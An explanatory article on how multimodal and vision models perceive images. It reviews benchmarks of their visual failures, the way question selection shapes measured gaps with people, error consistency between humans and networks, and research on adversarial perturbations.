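A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector. To add a picture, the software typically resizes it and cuts it into patches, as a vision transformer does. An encoder, often one trained on captioned pictures, like CLIP's, turns the patches into features. A small network converts the features into vectors that the language model can process alongside the question. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, using attention to draw on both the text and the picture's vectors.

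Suppose a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels includes a street sign with letters 40 pixels tall. If the software shrinks the photograph to 1,000 by 750 pixels, the letters become 10 pixels tall and perhaps 6 wide. If the model then divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, or four to five letters and some of the wall around them. The whole photograph becomes just under 1,000 tokens.

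Multimodal models can lose visual detail at several stages. Resizing may make text in the image illegible. The encoder may omit details that captions seldom mention, since "a dog on a lawn" describes a dog facing either left or right. Even if the visual tokens contain the detail, the language model may still give the answer its training made more likely.

Miscounting the legs of a five-legged dog can result from a sensible way of combining evidence. Suppose the visual tokens favour five legs over four by 20 to 1, but four-legged dogs outnumber five-legged ones by 1,000 to 1 in the training data. Multiplying the odds gives 50 to 1 in favour of four legs, so the model answers "four". A person who counts the legs one by one has far stronger visual evidence, which outweighs the rarity of five-legged dogs.

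Some experiments suggest that some of these errors come from the image encoder. *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* (2025) tested ways to improve models on visual puzzles that people solve easily. Worked examples in the prompt didn't help, nor did further training of the language part, but the models adapted quickly with training of the encoder. *HueManity* (2025) tested nine leading models of the time on letters and digits hidden in patterns of coloured dots, like those in colour-blindness tests. People did much better than the models, and so did a ResNet-50 trained for the task, so the images contained enough information to identify the characters. However, that training gave the ResNet-50 an advantage over the other models.

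### The first tests of visual blindness

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues looked for visual differences that the encoder misses. They found pairs of photographs that CLIP represents almost identically but that DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, represents quite differently. They then asked multimodal models the same question about both photographs, such as which way an animal is facing. The correct answers differed, and a model scored only if it got both right. People found the questions easy, but the leading models of the time often failed.

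In the same year, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used even simpler pictures in *Vision language models are blind*, with questions such as whether two circles overlap or how often two coloured lines cross. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo and colleagues tested how expectations affect models' answers by altering pictures of familiar things. For example, they gave an animal an extra leg and asked models to count its legs. The models tended to give the normal number.

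At least some of this evidence is out of date for newer models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes the test built from Tong's image pairs as largely saturated, meaning that current models get most of it right. Models have probably improved at following lines too. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave models three tries at each question and counted it as solved if at least one answer was correct. On line tracing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28% of the questions and its newer GPT-6 Astra solved 84%. The percentages imply only 25 questions, but a rise from 7 to 21 is too large to be chance.

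Expectation still causes errors. One of Su and colleagues' pictures is a comic with the non-word "cirto" in a jagged speech bubble. GPT-6 Astra read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries, and three other models did the same every time. The word suits a jagged bubble, so the models probably replaced the actual letters with ones that made sense.

### Right once and right every time

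The best models now make few mistakes on elementary questions when they get one try at each. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, some with pictures and some with text only. One task is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly.

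The exam also measures consistency. Its prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. The five best models passed an average of 85.8% of families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives individual models' scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, scoring 97.8% on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

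GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of families. With a single-try accuracy of 97.8%, it would have passed only about 70% (0.978^16) if its errors were spread at random, so they must cluster in a few families. Someone who uses it for other tasks is more likely to find that it handles most kinds of question reliably and a few kinds badly than to see occasional errors on every kind.

The single-try scores are higher than those of the people who checked the questions. According to Faisal, these raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, even though the exam includes only questions that at least three of four raters answered correctly. People would also score lower under the stricter rule, because they occasionally make mistakes through inattention.

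Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual perception. Faisal reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths account for 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects for 23%. These shares of errors depend on how many of the prompts involve pictures, and they don't give the error rate on visual questions.

### Scanning, tracing and comparing

Models do far worse when a task requires sustained inspection of a picture. Zhang and colleagues built ActiveVision, a test made up of 17 such tasks. Some involve scanning a whole picture, such as counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial view. Others involve following a structure, such as a rope through a tangle, or comparing shapes in different parts of the picture.

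A program first drew the exact geometry of each picture, so the researchers knew the right answer. An image generator then repainted the drawing as a realistic scene, for example by turning a chain of arrows into stones linked by footprints. The program chose shapes and positions at random so that no short description could capture them. A model that reasoned only from a summary such as "ten ropes on driftwood" would not have enough information to answer.

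Three people got 96.1% of the 85 questions right, taking about half a minute on each. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 10.6% (nine questions) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, though a difference of six questions is weak evidence of which model sees better. An image generator might add or remove a crossing while repainting an image, but the high human score shows that this rarely spoiled a question.

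GPT-5.5 got two questions right without seeing the pictures. It also got two right with the pictures but with its reasoning turned off, so the pictures did not measurably improve its score in that setting.

The models undercounted objects, and the share they missed grew with the number present. When following a path, they usually went wrong at the first or second step, and none completed a path correctly on the three tasks that required listing the stops in order. Such early errors suggest that the models could not reliably trace the path to begin with, rather than that they forgot their place along the way.

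When comparing two panels, the models tended to report no differences. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the real differences and reported 21% of identical items as different. At medium reasoning effort and above, it reported no differences at all, so it missed every real one and raised no false alarms.

Some of these scores are probably out of date. Zhang and colleagues tested models available up to July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra was available. Astra scored three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on Su and colleagues' line-tracing test. The ropes and mazes in ActiveVision may be harder than those lines, so the size of any improvement there is uncertain.

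### Counting and reading what is there

*HumanSightBench*, from November 2026, covers a wider range of visual skills with 2,876 questions. Su and colleagues kept a question only if it was clear, had a single answer visible in the image, and could not be answered from the text alone. Three people also had to answer it correctly and independently. The researchers then removed questions that models already answered reliably. The table shows the share of the remaining questions that each of three models, out of eight, solved in at least one of three tries.

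| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising grids | 54.3% | 92.6% | 63.0% |
| Recognising shapes | 61.9% | 89.9% | 84.2% |
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Judging mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Reading charts | 55.8% | 78.7% | 67.4% |
| Recognising characters | 19.6% | 53.9% | 66.9% |
| Reading text content | 16.8% | 45.3% | 42.3% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% | 22.9% |
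| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% | 63.9% |

Counting is the weakest skill for all three, and the best score among the eight models was GPT-6 Astra's 27.5%. One task is to count the rings in a picture that have exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106, but GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121 on separate tries. Some models described counting region by region and gave coordinates for what they counted, but their totals were wrong and changed from one try to the next.

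Most people could count 106 rings with patience, but they would not call it easy. Su and colleagues also let annotators zoom in on the original images, while the software shrank the images for some of the models. This difference in image size may explain part of the gap between annotators and models.

In other examples, the models used local details and missed the whole. One picture hides a panda in zigzag stripes. Of the four models whose answers Su and colleagues show, GPT-6 Astra called it a cat twice and a tiger once, and the others also chose cats, tigers or foxes. In another picture, a small fox faces the viewer but looks to the left, and all four models said on every try that it was looking at the viewer. These examples come from questions that all four models failed, so they show kinds of error but not how common each kind is.

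Counting a question as correct if a model gets it right at least once in three tries overstates the model's accuracy. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, which is the accuracy a user who asks once would see. Its chance of at least one correct answer in three tries is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and its chance of three correct answers is under 3%. Most real test sets include some questions that a model always gets right and others that it always gets wrong, which brings the three figures closer together.

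### Seeing and inferring

Answering a question about a scene often requires inferring something the picture doesn't show directly, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, collected 522 such questions, 288 about images and 234 about videos. In one video, a person runs after a bus and then stops, and the question is why. In one image, the label on a beaker is hidden, but the labels on the beakers beside it go up in equal steps. Guo and colleagues rejected any question that a close-up of the right spot would answer.

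People got 93.1% right, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models, got 53.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 got 44.6%. On the images alone, people got 94.1% and GPT-6 Astra got 55.6%, so video explains little of the gap between them. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so it was using them to answer.

The questions were meant to test inference, but Guo and colleagues classified 53% of 8,573 wrong answers as errors of perception. The most common perception error was misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role, at 20% of all errors. The other perception errors involved the direction something faces, its size, or objects that overlap in the picture but stand at different distances. Another 41% of all errors involved things the model had to infer, and only 5% were faulty reasoning from correct facts.

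The boundary between perception and inference errors is unclear here. The most common cause of error, at 21%, was overlooking a decisive visual clue, which Guo and colleagues count as a failure of inference. Counting it as a failure of perception would raise perception's share of the errors to 74%, close to the 73% in Humanity's First Exam. But the two figures come from different questions and different ways of sorting errors, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

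### More reasoning, or another look

Language models can often solve harder problems if they write out more reasoning before answering, but this helps less, and less consistently, on visual questions. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved accuracy far less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks. On ActiveVision, raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting increased accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6% and multiplied the cost per question by almost a hundred. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, raising GPT-6 Astra from medium to maximum effort increased its accuracy at judging what is physically feasible from 41% to 56%, but its accuracy at judging what is within reach stayed at 22%.

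One likely reason is that the encoder usually processes the picture only once. The language model can attend to different visual tokens as it reasons, but it can't recover a detail that none of them contains. Encoding an enlarged crop of the original picture can capture the missing detail, because the same few letters now fill many patches.

Models that run as agents can write and run their own image-processing code. On ActiveVision, tools raised scores to 50.6% for Claude Fable 5, 37.6% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. They helped most in comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure it against the candidates. Following a path remained hard for all but Claude Fable 5, which answered 10 of 25 questions correctly, and none of the three solved any question about counting tangled loops. Agents took 12 to 15 minutes per question.

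An agent needs to see well enough to check a visual tool's results before it can use the tool safely, but the agents often failed to notice that their code had gone wrong. One wrote a program to find the corridors of a hedge maze, and the program treated a shadowed hedge as open ground. The agent then looked at the path drawn over the picture and accepted it, even though it ran straight through the hedge.

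Guo and colleagues found a similar limit using 388 of their questions. Tools raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 59.3%. Across all the agents they compared, errors from overlooked clues fell from 154 to 110, but errors from treating overlapping objects as equally distant fell only from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat picture reveals small details but adds no information about depth.

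### What a low score means when failures choose the questions

The gap between people and models on these tests depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose people and a model each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the questions that the people got right and the model got wrong, about 90 remain. The people score 100% on those questions and the model scores zero, although both scored 90% on the full set.

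ImageNet-based tests built from failures also have wrong labels, which careful human checks can reduce. But checking each question with people adds to the effect in this example, because it removes every question that people get wrong.

*HumanSightBench* comes closest to this design, since three people had to answer each question correctly and the researchers removed questions that were easy for models. As Su and colleagues point out, its 65.6% figure therefore doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra misreads everyday pictures. The selection can also distort comparisons between models. If the researchers screened questions with GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, they removed questions the older model was good at but not those that only the newer one was good at, which would exaggerate the progress in line tracing.

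The filter in Humanity's First Exam was much weaker. An original question had to cause at least one error when five models, among them GPT-5.5 and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tried it four times each. If every model had a 95% chance of being right on each try, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even a question that models get right 99% of the time would pass the filter about one time in five. Models can therefore score high on the exam even though its questions were selected for causing errors. The leading models also made significant progress on the exam in the months after the researchers selected the questions in May and June 2026, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

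Zhang and colleagues took five pictures from each of their 17 generators, without selecting individual pictures by how hard they were for models. But they designed the tasks so that a single glance wouldn't be enough, so 10.6% is a fair score for GPT-5.5 on this type of task but weak evidence about its performance on other pictures. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, the selection favoured people. Reviewers admitted only 522 of 3,466 proposed questions and had to agree unanimously on the answer, which removed many questions that would have divided the people who later took the test. The human score of 93.1% is therefore a high estimate of how well people read scenes in general, but the selection can't explain why the best model got nearly half of the remaining questions wrong.

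### Where models beat people

Leading models do better than people on some spatial questions that nobody selected in this way. In *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), programs generated the questions from a scene and a described movement. For example, one question might be which object a cup would be closest to if it moved 10 centimetres to the left. One part of the test uses photographs of robots' work tables, and the other uses simulated rooms. The table gives the results for the photographs, with both models at their highest reasoning effort.

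| Judgement after the movement | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object it is closer to | 87.8% | 93.5% | 90.9% |
| The three closest objects | 87.2% | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| How many objects are near it | 63.5% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Left or right of another object | 86.7% | 95.0% | 91.1% |
| Whether it is near another object | 81.0% | 88.6% | 87.2% |
| Whether something is hidden | 73.6% | 86.7% | 100.0% |
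| Nearer to the camera or farther | 70.4% | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| All questions | 77.2% | 89.9% | 88.9% |

Both models beat people on all seven judgements. The human average comes from 403 answers to part of the test, so its margin of error is about four points, and the lead of almost 13 points is unlikely to be due to chance. In the simulated rooms, people scored 64.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2%. Neither has a clear lead, because the human score is based on only 120 answers and has a margin of error of about nine points.

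The format suits the models in several ways. Coloured dots mark the objects, so the models don't have to search for them. The questions are multiple choice, and they describe movements in centimetres and give the width of a visible landmark as a scale, which turns part of the task into arithmetic. People may have judged by eye what a model could calculate, and might have done better with a ruler.

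Still, the results show that at least some current models can judge positions in photographs. Having to imagine the movement made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, which was only 3.1 points higher when Liu and colleagues showed it the scene after the movement and asked the same question.

Smaller open models were far behind, and training helped them unevenly. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.7% on the photographs, barely above the 37.6% expected from guessing. After Liu and colleagues trained it on questions about simulated rooms, it scored 59.6%, and its accuracy at naming the three closest objects rose from 7.9% to 58.0%. But its accuracy at counting nearby objects more than doubled in the simulated rooms while falling from 38.2% to 29.5% in the photographs.

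## Whether people and machines fail on the same images

A classifier can be as accurate as a person and still fail on different pictures. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed a vision transformer's mistakes and also compared its accuracy with that of the best human labeller from an earlier study. They used 1,000 ImageNet validation images, each with a list of acceptable labels. The model was right on 97.8% and the person on 97.4%, a difference of four images. But the model did better than the person on living things (97.4% against 95.4%) and worse on objects (98.1% against 99.0%).

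People reviewing a model's work can catch more of its errors if those errors fall on images that people find easy. But they can predict which images the model will get wrong only if they and the model find the same ones hard.

### How well people do on ImageNet

Naming ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes practice, and measured human accuracy depends heavily on who does the labelling. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes two people who learned many of the categories before taking the test. One practised on 500 images and had a top-5 error of 5.1%, while the other practised on 100 and had an error of 12.0%. Their mistakes overlapped so little that at least one of them was right on 97.6% of 204 images, compared with 95.1% for GoogLeNet, that year's winning network.

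Expert knowledge probably explains the newer model's lead on living things. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, point out that most people can't name a hundred dog breeds, though they can easily tell a dog from a chair. Their experiments therefore use the same 16 broad categories as the cue-conflict test. These categories are fairer to people but leave out the fine distinctions that networks are good at.

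### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans*, proposed a measure of whether two observers fail on the same images. It starts with the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, then corrects for the agreement that two independent observers would show:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

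If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same images, compared with chance. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. Suppose two observers are each right on 90% of images. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 88%, their error consistency is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. In 100 images, each makes ten mistakes, and they share four of them instead of the one expected by chance.

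Two observers with different accuracies can't have an error consistency of 1. If one is right on 90% of images and the other on 70%, they agree on at most 80%, even if the less accurate one repeats all of the other's mistakes. They would agree on 66% by chance, so their error consistency can't exceed 0.41. As a model becomes much more accurate than people, its maximum possible error consistency with them falls.

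In the 2014 figures, the less practised labeller and GoogLeNet were both right on 219 of 258 images and both wrong on seven. They agreed on 87.6% of the images, compared with 83.6% expected by chance, which gives an error consistency of about 0.25. Some of that consistency may come from wrong labels, which can make both appear to fail on the same image.

Two observers could also fail on the same images for different reasons, so a high value doesn't prove that they recognise things in the same way. A value near zero is better evidence that they recognise things differently.

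### The same objects, but different images

*Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) compared people, macaque monkeys and convolutional networks. The researchers placed 3D models of 24 objects at random angles and sizes on unrelated backgrounds. In each trial, an image appeared for a tenth of a second, and the viewer then chose which of two objects it had shown. The researchers collected more than a million answers from 1,472 people and five trained monkeys.

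The researchers calculated how well each group's pattern of difficulty matched that of the 1,472 people, using correlations adjusted for random variation in the answers. This measure differs from error consistency. The table compares the average difficulty of each object with differences between pictures of the same object.

| Compared with the large group of people | Which objects are hard | Which pictures of an object are hard |
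|---|---|---|
| Five other people | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Five monkeys | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Inception-v3, the closest network | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The network was about as good as the monkeys at predicting which objects people would confuse, but clearly worse at predicting which pictures would cause the confusion. Rajalingham and colleagues tried to close this gap by imitating the eye's sampling of the image and by training the network on pictures from the same source as the test pictures, but neither helped. The object's size, position, angle and contrast together explained only about 10% of the network's departures from human behaviour.

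Copies of Inception-v3 with different starting weights shared 79% of the variation in these departures, after correction for noise, and networks of other designs shared 70%. The networks had apparently learned something in common that people and monkeys had not.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found the same using error consistency. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency averaged 0.33 between two people but was only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, also scored 0.07 with people but 0.71 with ResNet-50.

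### How far newer models have closed the gap

By 2021 the best models had caught up with people in accuracy on altered images, but they still made different errors. Geirhos and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 kinds of altered image, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise, and the best models matched or beat people on most of them. CLIP's errors were the most like people's, with an error consistency of 0.28. Noisy Student was far more accurate than people overall, but its errors were not especially like theirs.

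More accurate models made more human-like errors on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures whose shape and texture conflict. On the other 12 kinds of image, their errors were no more human-like than those of less accurate models.

Training data seems to affect a network's errors more than its design does. On outline drawings, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.68 with VGG-16, a different network trained on the same images. Its consistency with another ResNet-50, trained on repainted images, was only 0.10. On silhouettes, the two values were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.67.

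Averaging over mild and severe alterations can hide differences between models. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, regrouped the 2021 data by how much each alteration lowered people's accuracy. They left out images so degraded that people were guessing, and counted how often a person and a model gave the same wrong answer. Convolutional networks made more humanlike errors than vision transformers on moderately hard images, but vision transformers were more humanlike on very hard ones. Image-text models matched people's errors well at both levels, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

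On silhouettes, the errors of some newer multimodal models overlap with people's about as much as two people's errors overlap. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with ten people on 80 silhouettes in 16 categories. The people averaged 72% accuracy, and 34 models beat them. Only four of the 34 also matched the average error consistency between two people, 0.49. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, came first.

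The evidence for human-like errors is limited, because 80 images leave wide margins of error and silhouettes are one of the kinds of image on which more accurate models had already tended to make more human-like errors. The human standard is also an average over pairs of people whose values range from 0.15 to 0.81. Still, the four models show that a model can be more accurate than people and make human-like errors, while the other 30 show that accuracy alone doesn't produce such errors.

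### Blurring the model's view

Part of the remaining difference comes from fine detail. In earlier work, Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, made the most human-like errors of any model on the 2021 images. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a simpler explanation for the human-like errors than the one researchers had suspected, which was that Imagen had learned to generate pictures.

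They tested this by blurring the pictures given to an ordinary image-text model, without retraining it. People had seen the pictures unblurred. The blur was a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual changes in brightness and removes rapid ones. The table also gives shape bias, the preference for shape over texture.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
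| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP model, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP model, pictures reduced to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP model, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring closed 60% of the gap in error consistency between the model and people. Shrinking the images alone put the model ahead of Imagen, so Imagen's advantage doesn't require learning to generate images. Most of the other models also agreed more with people after some blurring, but too much blurring reduced the agreement again.

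The blurred model is exactly as accurate as people, which by itself raises the highest error consistency it could reach. The errors that blurring caused must also have tended to fall on images that people found hard, because the model's error consistency would have fallen if it had lost the same six points through random errors.

Wolff and colleagues think that blurring works because it roughly matches what people take in at a glance. The eye's optics blur the image slightly, and early visual processing passes on little fine detail when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. A filter based on measurements of human sensitivity to detail gave nearly the same error consistency, 0.365. The model became less accurate without the fine detail, so that detail was useful evidence, but people made less use of it than the model did in this experiment.

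### Viewing time and the choice of images

In the 2021 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain. They did this to make the comparison fair to networks that process a picture in a single pass. They acknowledge that people might do better with more time, so a model that outperformed these participants might not outperform people who could look for longer.

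People recognise objects in unusual poses much better when they have more time to look. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, people with unlimited time recognised nearly all the rotated objects. When the researchers shortened the viewing time, people's accuracy fell to about the level of the vision-only networks, but they still made different errors, which suggests that people and networks were recognising the objects in different ways.

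In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo and colleagues measured each image's difficulty by how long people needed to see it to recognise the object. They flashed pictures from ImageNet and ObjectNet for different lengths of time and found that few in either collection required a long look. Models' accuracy fell sharply on those images, while people with enough time remained accurate. Because such images are rare in these datasets, a model can have a high average score and still do poorly on them.

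Long viewing creates a problem for error consistency, however, because people then make few mistakes, and many of those come from lapses of attention. Wolff and colleagues give this as one reason they did not repeat their blurring experiment with longer viewing.

The way researchers choose images can also make people and machines appear to differ. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At that step, the share of people who recognised the object fell by 71 percentage points on average, while the machines' accuracy on the same pictures fell by only 14 points. The researchers concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lack.

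But the researchers had chosen each picture at the point where people failed. When another team chose crops at the point where a neural network failed, the network showed a fairly large drop in recognition and people showed a small one. People and machines each appear unusually sensitive when tested on images chosen at their own point of failure.

### What adversarial perturbations show

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to exploit a particular model. The change is usually too small for a person to notice, but the classifier gives a different answer. Ordinary camera noise of the same strength rarely has this effect. The model must therefore be sensitive to patterns that people don't see or don't use.

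Researchers disagree about whether these patterns are flaws in the model or real properties of the images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that many are real. They altered training images so slightly that a picture of a dog still looked like a dog to a person, but an existing network classified it as, for example, a cat. They then trained a new network on the altered images, labelled with the existing network's wrong answers. The new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the faint patterns must have carried information that also helps to identify real cats and dogs.

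Nakkiran replied the same year by constructing perturbations that fooled a network, but a new network trained on the altered images learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures. Some adversarial perturbations therefore exploit flaws specific to the model. The two experiments are compatible, because a network can use real patterns that people ignore and also have faults of its own. The blurring results fit the idea that networks use such patterns, since removing fine detail made the model both less accurate and more like people.

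Training a network on perturbed images can make it resist those perturbations, but it doesn't make the network robust in general. Geirhos and colleagues tested five versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of this training. Versions with more of it relied more on shape, as people do, but were worse at recognizing images with ordinary noise or other random damage. Turning a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

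Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the opposite failure, in which a picture is altered so much that people can't recognise it but the model still classifies it correctly. On small CIFAR-10 pictures, a ResNet-18 remained 100% accurate, with nearly full confidence, at every level of alteration tested. People's accuracy fell from 85% on the original pictures to 8% on the most altered ones. Only five people took part, and the 8% figure comes from 12 answers, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

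The alterations destroyed texture much faster than outlines. If models' reliance on texture explained the difference between them and people, a network that relies more on shape should have recognised the altered pictures better. Borji tested this with a small vision transformer, which earlier studies had found to rely more on shape than convolutional networks do. On all but the mildest alterations, the transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its accuracy than a second convolutional network did, after adjustment for its lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

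This counts against the idea that relying on shape is enough to make a model see as people do. But Borji didn't measure whether this transformer preferred shape, and the second convolutional network may have had an advantage because its design was closer to the network the alterations targeted. Imagen is separate evidence for the same conclusion, since it followed shape even more often than people did but agreed with them less about which images were hard.
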